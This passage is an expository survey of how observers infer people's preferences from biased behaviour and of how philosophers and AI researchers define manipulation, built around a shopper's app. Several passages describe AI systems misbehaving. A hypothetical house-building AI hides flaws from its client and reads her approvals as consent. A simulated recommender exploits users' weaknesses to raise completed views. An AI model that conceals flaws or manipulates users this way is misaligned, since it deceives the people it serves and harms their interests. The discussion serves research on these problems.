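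Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a diner on a map that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. She sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into the second donut shop when she passes it. A perfect planner who wanted a donut would have gone to the first branch, which was closer, and one who wanted the café would have kept walking. But a naive planner who prefers the café could easily take her route.

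Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donut is worth 6 units when she eats it, the nearer branch is four steps from her starting point, and the café meal is worth *V*, with its benefit arriving after seven steps. She sets off for the café only if *V*/8 is more than 6/5, so *V* must be above 9.6. At the door of the second donut shop, the café's benefit is two steps away, and she gives in only if *V*/3 is less than 6, so *V* must be below 18. An observer who sees both choices can infer that *V* is between 9.6 and 18, so she values the café meal more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut at the door.

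A second diner takes a long detour to the café that avoids the donut shop. She may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But her route also passes a noodle shop that is closed. If she didn't know that, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. The observer cannot tell which explanation is right from the route alone, but can infer that if she was confident the noodle shop was open, she probably likes noodles best.

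The most relevant example for Ana is a person who eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking the detour on the second of the three occasions. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the detour makes sense for someone who knows her own weakness. Simply counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 50 people the same question, 27 of them (54%) chose the café. That majority is too small to establish that most people would agree with the model, but it does suggest that many people do more than count choices.

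In another of their experiments, 120 people saw the diner go to the café twice, then rated temptation as the best explanation for what she did next. Other participants saw only one trip and were not told that the diner knew which shops were open. When they wrote their own explanations, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary tastes more often than temptation. The model's ranking was similar, because temptation explains a single trip only if the values lie in a narrow range, like the one between 9.6 and 18.

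These experiments test only whether the model agrees with people, which doesn't show that it is right about anyone's preferences. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard. Agreement still matters if a machine has to get its normative assumptions from people. The experiments avoid the impossibility result only because their list of possible planners is short and sensible, and includes nobody who tries to fail.

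Ana's record of ten evenings contains too little information for this method, because it fits two different accounts of her. In the first, she has no bias, a *β* of 1, and a preference for buying worth 0.85. In the second, she has a *β* of 0.85 and halves all later benefits. Saving is really worth −4 + 6 = +2 to her, but in the evening it looks like −4 + 3 = −1. Both Anas buy seven times out of ten. Their choices would differ if the app let them lock it each morning for the coming evening. The first Ana would use the lock on about three mornings in ten and the second on about seven, because in the morning saving looks like +1 to her. Like the diner's route, the lock is informative because Ana decides on it well before the temptation arrives.

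### Where a list of mistakes could come from

A list of biases is only as good as the psychology behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if researchers leave out an important bias, the system will draw wrong conclusions about what people want. Letting the system learn the biases from data does not help by itself, because it could just as well learn that people are trying to fail. They suggest resource rationality as a source of constraints. This is the hypothesis that people make good use of the limited time, attention and computing power they have. In its usual form, a person adopts the way of deciding *h* that gives the highest value of

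E[*U*(*h*)] − cost(*h*)

where the first term is how well she does on average if she decides in that way, and the second is the effort it takes.

For example, suppose it takes Ana 1 unit of effort to check whether a discount is real, and she loses 5 units whenever she falls for a false one. If one discount in twenty is false, she loses 0.25 units on average by not checking, so not checking is sensible. If half of them are false, she loses 2.5 units on average, so she should check. If she doesn't, there are two explanations on a resource-rational account: she wrongly believes the shop is honest, or checking takes her more than 2.5 units of effort.

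Under this hypothesis, mistakes are much more likely when thinking takes a lot of effort or the stakes are low. This gives a reason to reject the explanation that Ana wants to be poor and keeps failing at it. Picking the worst option for that goal every time would take as much calculation as picking the best, so a shortage of time or attention could not explain her behaviour.

Noise itself may have an explanation of this kind. Rawat and Rust describe a result by Matějka and McKay that if information has a cost and people acquire the right amount of it, their choices follow the same exponential formula as noisy rationality. They also describe how Hoiles and colleagues applied the idea to YouTube comments. The method tests whether people's choices fit some combination of a reward function and a cost of attention, and estimates both.

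The weakness of the approach is that nobody directly observes how much effort attention takes. If the observer assumes it takes enough, almost any oversight seems reasonable, and several pairs of goals and limits again fit the same behaviour. A habit can also be efficient where someone learned it but harmful elsewhere, as Ana's half-price rule is in a shop that invents its discounts.

### What recent results can identify

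Several papers from 2026 prove what an observer can learn under stated assumptions. The survey by Rawat and Rust gives the baseline for someone whose choices follow the exponential formula. With the noise scale set to 1,

ln(*π*(*a*|*s*) / *π*(*a*′|*s*)) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*′)

where *π*(*a*|*s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and *Q* is the total value of an action, including everything that follows from it. Choices thus reveal only differences in long-run value. For Ana, 0.85 is the difference between everything that follows from buying and everything that follows from not buying, and it does not say how much she enjoys the parcel.

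To infer rewards from *Q*, economists usually assume that people's beliefs about the future are correct. They also assume that they know how much people discount the future and what the reward of one "anchor" action is in every situation. In a study of people who read serialised fiction online, the anchor was leaving the story, which was given a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor yields wrong rewards even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. Suppose, ignoring later consequences, that a researcher sets the reward for closing Ana's app at 0, and so puts buying at +0.85. If a countdown has made closing the app unpleasant, and the true reward for closing is −1, then the reward for buying is −0.15, and Ana gets nothing from the purchase except relief from the countdown.

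Observing the same person in a second environment can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that rewards become identifiable, up to a constant, if researchers observe her in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. She must still be rational in both. If researchers already know the goal, they can infer beliefs instead. Professional tennis players want to win the game, so researchers studying their serves could treat the reward as known and infer what the players believed about their chances. In either case, researchers need outside information about goals or beliefs to infer the other. Rawat and Rust find "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether such people choose badly because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong.

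*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives simple methods for inferring the preferences of someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new user of a film service. If the observer knows only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero, predicting that she will repeat her last choice in the same situation is enough to find her best action, but not to tell how much better it is than the others. If her choices instead settle into the exponential formula with a known *β*, the observer can recover the values of all the actions from how often she takes each one, provided the sum of those values is fixed.

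Both versions assume that Ana eventually learns. Suppose saving is worth 1 unit more to her than buying, and after a year she still buys on seven evenings out of ten. She loses an average of 0.7 units an evening, and the loss is not shrinking. An observer who assumes that it must shrink will conclude that saving is not better for her. The assumption is reasonable for someone new to a film service, but it rules out persistent mistakes like the one Ana may be making.

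Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace a formula for errors with a declared upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The observer keeps every reward function under which the person's behaviour stays within that limit. With several people, the observer keeps only the reward functions that satisfy all the limits at once.

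Suppose the values of saving and buying add up to 1, and Ana's declared limit is 0.2 an evening. If saving is better, she loses 0.7 of the gap in value on average, so the gap can be at most 0.29. If buying is better, she loses 0.3 of the gap, so it can be as large as 0.67. Her sister wants the same things, saves on nine evenings out of ten, and has a limit of 0.05. By the same reasoning, her choices alone imply that saving is better by at most 0.5 or buying by at most 0.06. Combining the two records, the possibilities range from buying being better by 0.06 to saving being better by 0.29, so most of the remaining range favours saving.

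Kim and colleagues prove that the set of possible reward functions never grows as people join the group, and that under certain conditions it narrows to the right ones even if nobody behaves nearly optimally. They also construct cases in which noisy rationality stays wrong by a fixed amount while their method gets arbitrarily close to the truth. However, the proofs assume that the declared limits are correct, and somebody has to set each limit by judging how irrational the person is. If saving is really worth 1 to Ana and buying 0, she falls short by 0.7, and a declared limit of 0.2 excludes the truth. If someone cautiously raises her limit to 0.7, her behaviour no longer rules out any reward function.

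### Leaving out suspect choices

In welfare economics, Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options by what people choose instead of trying to infer their hidden goals. They describe each choice by the available options and by "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the time of day or the default option, that may affect what a person chooses but should not affect what is good for her. They call one option unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Where her choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

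In the simplified version of Ana's case, she saves on quiet evenings and buys after a notification. The notification is an ancillary condition. Because she sometimes saves and sometimes buys, she unambiguously chooses neither. Bernheim and Rangel let the economist discard choices made when the person misperceived her options. A mistake is a choice made under such suspect conditions that conflicts with her choices under better ones. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors do not want to be hit by a car, and the choices they make when they notice the traffic are a better guide to what they want. If the economist has good reason to discard the choices Ana makes after notifications, she unambiguously chooses saving.

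Bernheim and Rangel want evidence of a mistake before they discard a choice. The evidence can be as simple as the person saying that she misunderstood, or failing a test of what she knew. For addiction, they use evidence from neuroscience. The brain has a system that learns which cues predict a reward, and repeated drug use makes this system malfunction when the person meets cues associated with the drug. They therefore set aside choices made around those cues and look at others, such as commitments made in advance. A notification is also a cue, but we would need similar evidence to show that it disrupts Ana's judgement rather than just reminding her of something she likes.

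Bernheim and Rangel reject two simple ways to decide which of a person's conflicting choices should count. One is to follow whatever she does most often. They object that there are many ways to count situations, and that people may decide best under conditions that rarely occur. In Ana's case, the company could change the count by sending more notifications. The other is to let the person choose which of her choices should stand. If she decides in the morning, that is one more choice made at a distance from the temptation, so it cannot settle whether people decide better at a distance. Asking her to choose between that decision and the original ones leads to an endless series of further choices.

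This approach handles manipulation better than the others in one respect, because Bernheim and Rangel include situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker" among those an economist might exclude. But their test depends on whether the person processed information properly, not on what anyone else did. It would exclude a choice Ana makes after a false "almost sold out" message, because the message misleads her about her options, but it might not exclude one she makes after a true message that arrives when she is lonely. If the app sends notifications every evening, there are also no evenings without them to use for comparison. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who decide under better conditions. For Ana, that would mean using the choices of someone like her who never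 installed the app.

### Whether a rational person lies underneath

All the methods that separate goals from errors assume that definite goals remain once the errors are removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this is often false. "Preference purification" is their term for trying to reconstruct what someone would have chosen without her mistakes. In their view, it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants to do. The formula *p*(*R*) = *π* has the same structure, with the reward function as the inner agent and the planner as the shell.

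One of the paper's examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. The median value of a mug was $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money, and $7.12 among students who were given a mug and then considered selling it. It seems unreasonable that owning a mug for a few minutes should double its value, but that doesn't show which number is the mistake, and there may be no correct number.

Infante and colleagues develop this into a thought experiment. Joe eats at a cafeteria and picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. They imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited attention, knowledge, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations do not settle which is better overall, he can still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and taking it breaks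 no rule of reasoning. In that case, removing all of Joe's errors would leave his choices as dependent on the display as before.

Infante and colleagues argue that even if rationality required a complete ranking of options, SuperReasoner might have to invent a preference to comply, and an invented preference would not be evidence of what Joe wants. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by arguing that it can rest on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together and so does not require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't guarantee that there is only one way to make Joe's attitudes fit together.

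Infante and colleagues accept that the objection has limits. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product at different prices, and a household that picks the expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake. The objection is also weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who leave conflicts unresolved when the evidence doesn't settle them. It is strongest against a system that has to produce a reward function whatever the evidence. Ana may have a settled wish to save but no settled preference about a particular jacket at a particular price. Evans and colleagues could spread probability over several values for the jacket, but this would represent the observer's uncertainty about what it is worth to Ana, not her own indecision.

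An assistant can also wrongly infer a settled preference because of the options it offers. Some people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If an assistant offers such a person only B and C, it will see her choose B and become confident that B is her favourite.

### Not wanting and not being able

A model of a person can also leave out her abilities. Suppose someone wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but cannot do it without a hint. She gives up, and her AI assistant has to decide whether to offer one. Its designers built it to treat her as its partner in a game whose goal only she knows, and to interpret her moves as good play given that goal.

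Suppose the assistant starts out 50% sure that she wants the solution. It assumes that someone who wanted it would give up 5% of the time, and someone who didn't would give up 95% of the time. After she gives up once, the probability that she wants the solution falls to 5%. If solving the puzzle is worth 10 units to someone who wants to, and giving a hint carries a penalty of 1 unit, the hint's expected value of 0.5 is less than the penalty, so the assistant withholds it. When she gives up on another puzzle of the same kind, the probability falls to 0.3%.

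An assistant that took her inability into account would recognize that she would give up whether or not she wanted the solution, so her giving up is not evidence either way. The probability that she wants it would stay at 50%, the hint would have an expected value of 5, and the assistant would offer it. The first assistant may correctly predict that she will fail without help and still misread her failure, because its rule for interpreting her choices assumes that she plays well. A little noise or a slight bias in her choices would not cause this problem, since she would still do better at things she wanted to do.

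Ana could be in the same position. If the setting that turns off notifications is in a menu she has never found, she will leave them on, and an observer who assumes she knows about the setting will conclude that she likes them. The model of Evans and colleagues improves on this because it can attribute a false belief to her, but only if its designers have thought to include the menu.

### When the influencer is missing from the model

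Now suppose the app sends a notification on seven evenings out of ten and Ana buys on exactly those evenings. An observer who doesn't know about the notifications has to attribute their effect to something else. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how researchers learn travellers' preferences, explains more generally that if a model omits part of the situation, the reward it learns can reflect people's beliefs, the constraints on them, or how cases entered the data.

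We can calculate the size of the error for present bias. On a quiet evening, Ana loses 2.5 units now by passing up a purchase and gains 6 later, which she counts as 3. The observer thinks that every evening is like this. To explain why she buys 70% of the time at *β* = 1, the observer has to infer that saving is worth −0.85 to her, and therefore that she counts the later 6 units as only 1.65. The observer concludes that she weights the future at 0.28, when the true figure is 0.5. The other methods make different errors.

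| Method | Explanation of Ana's purchases if the model omits the notifications |
|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | She prefers buying, by 0.85 units at *β* = 1 |
| Present bias with noise | She weights the future at 0.28 instead of 0.5 |
| Resource rationality | Paying attention costs her a lot |
| A person who learns | She has found out that buying is at least as good as saving |
| Declared limits on error | Buying may be much better, and saving can be better only as far as the limit allows |
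| Unambiguous choice | She sometimes chooses each, so there is no answer |

Each of the first four explanations attributes to Ana an effect that the company caused. If the observer treats the effect as a preference, the system will show her more to buy. If the observer treats it as a bias, the system may help her commit in advance, which could be useful, but it won't change the notifications. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that a reward learned from people's comparisons of chatbot answers can produce a useful system without measuring what is good for people.

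Adding the notifications to the model as one more feature of the situation improves its predictions, since the observer will now see that Ana buys after a notification and saves otherwise. But the observer still can't tell why the notifications came when they did. The company may send them on evenings when it predicts from its data that she is about to buy anyway, in which case they cause few of her purchases. Or it may send them when she is tired and would otherwise have saved, in which case they cause nearly all of them. Both policies could produce the same ten evenings. To choose between them, the observer must also model what the company knows about Ana, what it wants from her, and what it would have done if she had behaved differently. The methods described so far model only Ana and assume that her surroundings do not respond to her weaknesses.

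The omission is most serious when the system learning a person's goals is also the one influencing her choices. Imagine an AI that builds houses for a client, who can approve each one or have it torn down. One in five has flaws, but the AI hides them so well that she never notices, and she approves every house. The AI assumes that she chooses well given her goals, so it expects a client who minded hidden flaws to reject one house in five. The chance that such a client would approve ten houses in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, while a client who didn't mind would certainly approve them all. Ten approvals are therefore evidence, by about 9 to 1, that she doesn't mind hidden flaws, and twenty are evidence by about 87 to 1, even though she doesn't know about the flaws in around four of those twenty houses.

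## What makes an influence manipulative?

To include the notifications in a model of Ana, an observer has to decide what kind of influence they are. Nearly everyone she deals with influences her, including the friend who reminds her that she meant to save. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what separates it from harmless influences in the same region. Four cases show where they disagree:

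- A surgeon who would rather not operate tells a patient that one in ten people dies from the operation. This is true, but it is equally true that nine in ten survive.
- An employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they object.
- A shop's chatbot tells Ana she has wonderful taste, because customers who hear this buy more.
- Ana's app sends her a truthful message about an expiring offer, at the hour when the company's data suggest she is most likely to give in.

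### Getting around a person's reason

One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) objects that this definition is too strict. The power of subliminal messages is probably a myth, and people subjected to guilt trips and exaggerations still deliberate, as do the patient and Ana.

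Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more influential version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The surgeon's wording probably qualifies, since few patients notice that "one in ten dies" affects them differently from "nine in ten survive". Ana's case is less clear. She can see the notification, but she can't find out why it came at nine in the evening without the company's data.

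Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for this view because they are very hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. That would cover the chatbot, since it praises Ana openly and she may not suspect why. But a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose.

A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, includes too much. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may give a smoker no new information, and a candidate who dresses well for an interview gives the employer little evidence of what they will be like at work, yet neither is obviously manipulative. Counting some emotional appeals as rational doesn't help much, because we would still have to say which ones.

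### Tricks, pressure and mistakes

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person's fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This account covers a case that Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of an override misses, in which the bank uses false warnings to frighten Ana into saving. Her formal regret is zero, but her fear is unfounded, so on his account the bank has manipulated her even though she saves.

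The surgeon is harder to judge by this standard, because a 10% risk of death justifies some fear. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear the survival rate than the death rate. The two groups can't both be responding only to the risk, but as with the two prices for a coffee mug, the difference doesn't show which response is mistaken. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires a state of mind to be faulty or only requires the manipulator to think it is. The second option is hard to apply to a recommender, which need not have any view about which emotions suit which situations.

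A third approach focuses on pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the peace, without being convinced or forced. Nagging and emotional blackmail work similarly, and so does the notification. In the earlier calculation, it makes not buying an immediate loss of 4 units for Ana instead of 2.5. However, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, since a convincing lie can manipulate someone without any pressure.

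Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. In his 2025 Mistake Account, Noggle argues that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure produces an akratic choice, one made against one's better judgement. This suits an observer who is already modelling Ana's mistakes, but it requires the observer to know which of her judgements is the better one. On the evening of the notification, saving looks like −1 to her, so the app has induced a mistake only if her better judgement is her morning resolution rather than her evening view. Pressure also probably doesn't always work through akrasia, since a parent may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

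| Account | True statistic | Pension default | Chatbot's praise | Timed notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if the patient misses the effect of the wording | Yes, if staff miss the effect of inertia | Only if a hidden motive is enough | Yes, if hidden timing is enough |
| Trickery | Only if the fear exceeds the risk | Usually not | Yes, if the praise is unearned | Only if it draws too much attention to the offer |
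| Pressure | No | Hardly, if leaving is easy | Only if she feels she owes a purchase in return | Yes, mildly |
| Induced mistake | Only if the fear exceeds the risk | Only if staying enrolled is a mistake | Yes, if the praise is unearned | Yes, if buying goes against her better judgement |

Defenders of defaults point out that somebody has to choose one, just as the surgeon has to mention either deaths or survivors first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man riding a crowded train to a job interview. He will inevitably bump into people, but that does not excuse him for deliberately bumping a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The example shows that an influence can be unavoidable in general and still be wrong to use on purpose. Not every deliberate default is manipulative, however, and an employer who explains the default and makes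 it easy to opt out has a good defence.

An influence can also be manipulative when its results are good. Most people would forgive someone who used a guilt trip to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner, but they would still have preferred an honest method. The same is true of a helper who tricked Ana into saving. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a person can also be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers who claim that online technology reduces autonomy have to test this separately from whether it manipulates people.

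### Manipulation without a human manipulator

The philosophers mostly have human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how an AI system could manipulate people without its designers meaning it to. They examine four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can diagram what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. For Ana's app, the path runs from the notification to her urge to buy, then to the purchase and the reward. But a system may never learn to act on its incentive, and a system with random settings could, in principle, manipulate someone by chance.

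Carroll and colleagues add that incentives matter more when a system plans over a longer period. A recommender can't make someone addicted with a single video, but over many days it could steer her into a long series that she keeps watching because of the time she has already put in (the sunk cost fallacy). Some platforms have considered optimising for long-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait, but this could allow slower and less visible forms of manipulation.

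Intent here means only that a system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect an objective, and doesn't imply that the system has a mind. One proposed test is whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Researchers could simulate an Ana who is weakest at eight in the morning and see whether the notifications move. If they do, the system is responding to her reactions. If they still arrive at nine in the evening, it may just be following a schedule. This test is much more practical than asking what Ana would do if she had different goals, because it examines the system rather than her. However, a system that had learned when she enjoys hearing about offers would also move its notifications.

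They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion otherwise. Nagging fits this badly, because they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable option, and the nagged parent still has two. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

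Judging whether an influence harmed someone requires choosing what to compare their situation with, and any choice involves a value judgement. Changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations through inertia alone. Many people consider this a benefit, although one can object that it replaces deliberation. Some researchers have avoided the question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition would include a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises, because its purpose is to change what the student believes.

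The notification comes closest to having all four features. The company profits from it, the system probably adjusts the timing to Ana's responses, and she can't see this happening. Whether it harms her depends on whether she wants to save. The chatbot's praise is similar. The surgeon and the employer act intentionally but fairly openly, and both may do some good. Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four features into a definition, but they recommend precautions such as auditing in the meantime.

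### A recommender that exploits bias

Exploiting a person's biases is harder to classify than lying to her or threatening her, because the influence may consist only of offering her something that she then chooses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates this with a recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and earns a reward of 1 if the user watches it to the end.

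Every video has ten features, each with a number between 0 and 1. Five concern things people value, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks that keep people watching, such as cliff-hangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for preferences and five for susceptibility to the tricks. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Then the probability that the user finishes the video is

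P(finish) = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

Only preferences count towards the user's benefit. Watching a video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user and doing something else is worth 0, so watching is a waste of time if Δ_R² is above 0.1.

Suppose a recommender chooses between two videos to maximize completed views. The first suits the user's tastes well but has few effective tricks (Δ_R² = 0.05, Δ_p² = 0.6). The user has a 52% chance of finishing it and gains 5 units from watching. The second suits the user less well but exploits the user's weaknesses more effectively (Δ_R² = 0.15, Δ_p² = 0.1). The user has a 78% chance of finishing it and loses 5 units from watching. The recommender will pick the second video.

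In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the recommender that got users to finish more of its videos was worse for them. Averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them with an average value of about −2.4. One that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences got them to finish only about 46%, but gave them an average value of about +3. The size and sign of these values depend on the assumed break-even point of 0.1, so they are weak evidence about any real platform.

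Nobody lied to these users or threatened them, and the recommender had no rule for exploiting anyone. It also did not need to distinguish preferences from weaknesses, because the two distances play the same role in the formula for finishing a video. Swapping the labels "preference" and "weakness" would leave every predicted view unchanged. Only the formula for the user's benefit, which the researchers wrote, separates the two. In a real recommender, somebody would have to decide whether a person's love of cliff-hangers is a preference or a weakness.

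Michael Klenk's 2022 definition fits this case best. He holds that a manipulator influences someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons for that person to do what the manipulator wants. A company that tests different message times and keeps whichever sells most would meet this definition even if no one wished Ana harm. The definition assumes less about the manipulator's state of mind than most do, but it still needs an account of what counts as a reason for the person being influenced.

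The simulation also matters for methods that infer people's biases and goals together. An estimate of Ana's present bias is as useful to a shop as it is to an assistant helping her save. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for an AI to learn values directly than to learn biases and deduce values from them. In their model, a recommender that starts with information only about the user's preferences does the least damage at first. But as it learns the user's weaknesses from what they watch, its results fall towards the same −2.4 as the others. If a system's goal is completed views, then starting it without information about people's biases protects them only temporarily.

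Real recommenders can also change what people want while exploiting their biases. *what are biases anyway* describes systems that draw people towards more and more extreme videos. One can see this as exploiting confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever agrees with one's existing views, but it ends up changing people's preferences.

### Whether manipulation takes effort

Manipulation may differ from ordinary error in how it comes about. People often make mistakes without any help, but a message that reliably turns a particular person against her own goals may be hard to find. In Armstrong's abstract model of human bias, an AI describes two options to a person and asks which is better. It can choose among logically equivalent descriptions, one perhaps a paragraph long and another ten volumes, and with the right choice it can get any answer. One participant in an online discussion of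 the model proposed building on this difference by assuming that manipulation takes considerable optimisation power, meaning a lot of searching for the words or actions that work, so that a description chosen at random will rarely be manipulative.

The same participant sketched a way to make this precise. If a robot has *n* possible actions at each step and picks among them at random, a particular sequence *x* of length |*x*| comes up with probability *n*^(−|*x*|). Call the set of manipulative sequences *S*. The assumption is then that

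Σ_{x∈S} *n*^(−|*x*|) < *ε*

for some small number *ε*, so a robot acting at random would almost never manipulate anyone. The model further assumes that a person's decisions approach the best possible ones over time unless the robot produces one of these sequences. An observer could then treat her long-run behaviour as good evidence of her goals, except where something has been optimising against her.

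Suppose an app could change Ana's habits only by reaching her at the right hour on seven days in a row. An app that picked the hour at random each day would succeed about once in 4.6 billion weeks (24⁷). If her purchases followed such a pattern, chance would be a poor explanation.

But much everyday manipulation takes little computation, partly because people's weaknesses are common and well known. One message at one bad hour would arrive by chance about every 24 days, and a false "almost sold out" label takes no searching. Children learn to nag without much computing power, and the simulated recommender needed only to choose the best of 1,000 videos. The assumption about learning is also too optimistic. Another participant doubted that people come close to the truth even when nobody manipulates them, and Ana could keep going into the bakery for years because of her present bias.

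Honest persuasion can also take a lot of effort. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) presents a result in computational complexity that helps explain why work such as litigation and strategic communication has needed so much skilled labour. It also warns that systems that can explain things will generally be powerful tools for manipulation. Evidence of optimisation can therefore show that an influence was not accidental, which helps distinguish the app from the bakery, but it does not show that the influence was manipulative, because a good teacher's lesson would show the same signs.

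### Where counsel ends

The resemblance between the teacher and the manipulator is central to a more general doubt that Steven Byrnes (2026) raises in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. He argues that there may be no principled boundary between advising someone and manipulating her, or at least none that would help in building safe AI.

Byrnes begins with how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will and regard Ahmed as his instrument. According to Byrnes, this view treats a person's free will as if it had no causes. In reality, everything a person wants has earlier causes, including her biology, her surroundings and the people she has talked to. The better an AI can predict how a person will respond, the less sense it makes to ask whether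 a decision began with her. He adds that the choice of word partly expresses approval, since people call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

Byrnes then considers several replacements for the everyday concept. Penalising an AI for any change in what a person wants would also penalise it for telling her the truth. Measuring how much difference an influence makes has the same flaw, because good advice can also make a large difference. Another test is whether an influence moves her towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time to reflect, but Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a definite result and does not know how to train an AI to care about it.

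A more promising idea is an AI that supplies relevant information but does not care what the person concludes. Ana's assistant would tell her what she had spent this month and be indifferent to what she did next. Byrnes grants that this matches our intuitions well but still rejects it. He thinks the most important job for very capable AI will be to discover new and unintuitive truths and explain them to people, and that explaining them well requires caring whether the listener understands. He wants an AI that notices where people are confused and plans how to clear up the confusion. Such an AI is planning to change people's beliefs, and changing their beliefs tends to change their desires.

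It seems that an AI can aim for understanding without aiming for a particular decision, much as a maths teacher can want the class to follow a proof without minding whether anyone becomes a mathematician. Aiming for understanding is not a complete safeguard, though, because more accurate beliefs can lead to a worse choice. Suppose Ana believes one fund earns 1% a year and another earns 2%, when they really earn 0.5% and 0.67%. A salesman for the first fund truthfully shows her the second fund's record. She now knows that the second earns 0.67%, but still believes that the first earns 1%, so she moves her money to the first, which really earns less. An assistant that cared about her understanding would have corrected both figures. The aim therefore has to be understanding of whatever matters to the decision, and judging what matters takes some idea of what Ana wants.

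Sceptics have not shown that the boundary doesn't exist. One reply to earlier scepticism was that the failure of simple definitions is weak evidence against a better one, though the better one might be too complicated to grasp, or might turn out to be several concepts under one name. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that capable minds must contain some internal version of non-manipulation, because a general intelligence has to divide its goals into subgoals and would stop functioning if the process working on one subgoal could take over the resources meant for another. The commenter suggests that this internal version might be a natural concept that no one has described yet. Byrnes replies that people avoid the problem simply by keeping the larger goal in mind. Even if the commenter is right, the concept still has to be defined, as the commenter admits.

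A more useful reply draws on the philosophers' accounts. Byrnes, reviewing the literature on AI alignment, mainly argues against the idea of an uncaused will, which neither the trickery account nor Klenk's needs. On both accounts, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it relates to a person's reasons, and a fully caused person can still respond to reasons well or badly. Both accounts do need a standard for good reasons, which is one of the normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. The boundary between manipulation and other influence may therefore be real enough relative to a standard that people share, even though an AI that had only learned to predict people would have no way to find it.

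Some philosophers have stopped looking for an exact definition. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, united by the image of operating a person like a machine. The features include exploiting someone's vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency and effects the person doesn't want, so an influence can be more or less manipulative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for a law against the worst forms. This is probably the most practical view for Ana's helper, because the helper can ask which of these features the notification has without deciding whether it is "really" manipulation.

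### One company's rules

AI companies can't wait for philosophers to agree on what makes influence manipulative, because their chatbots influence people every day. In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic describes how it wants its chatbot Claude to behave. The document, which also guides Claude's training, describes flattery and manipulation as corrosive and says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with. It also says that Claude should not encourage excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this is not in a person's genuine interest.

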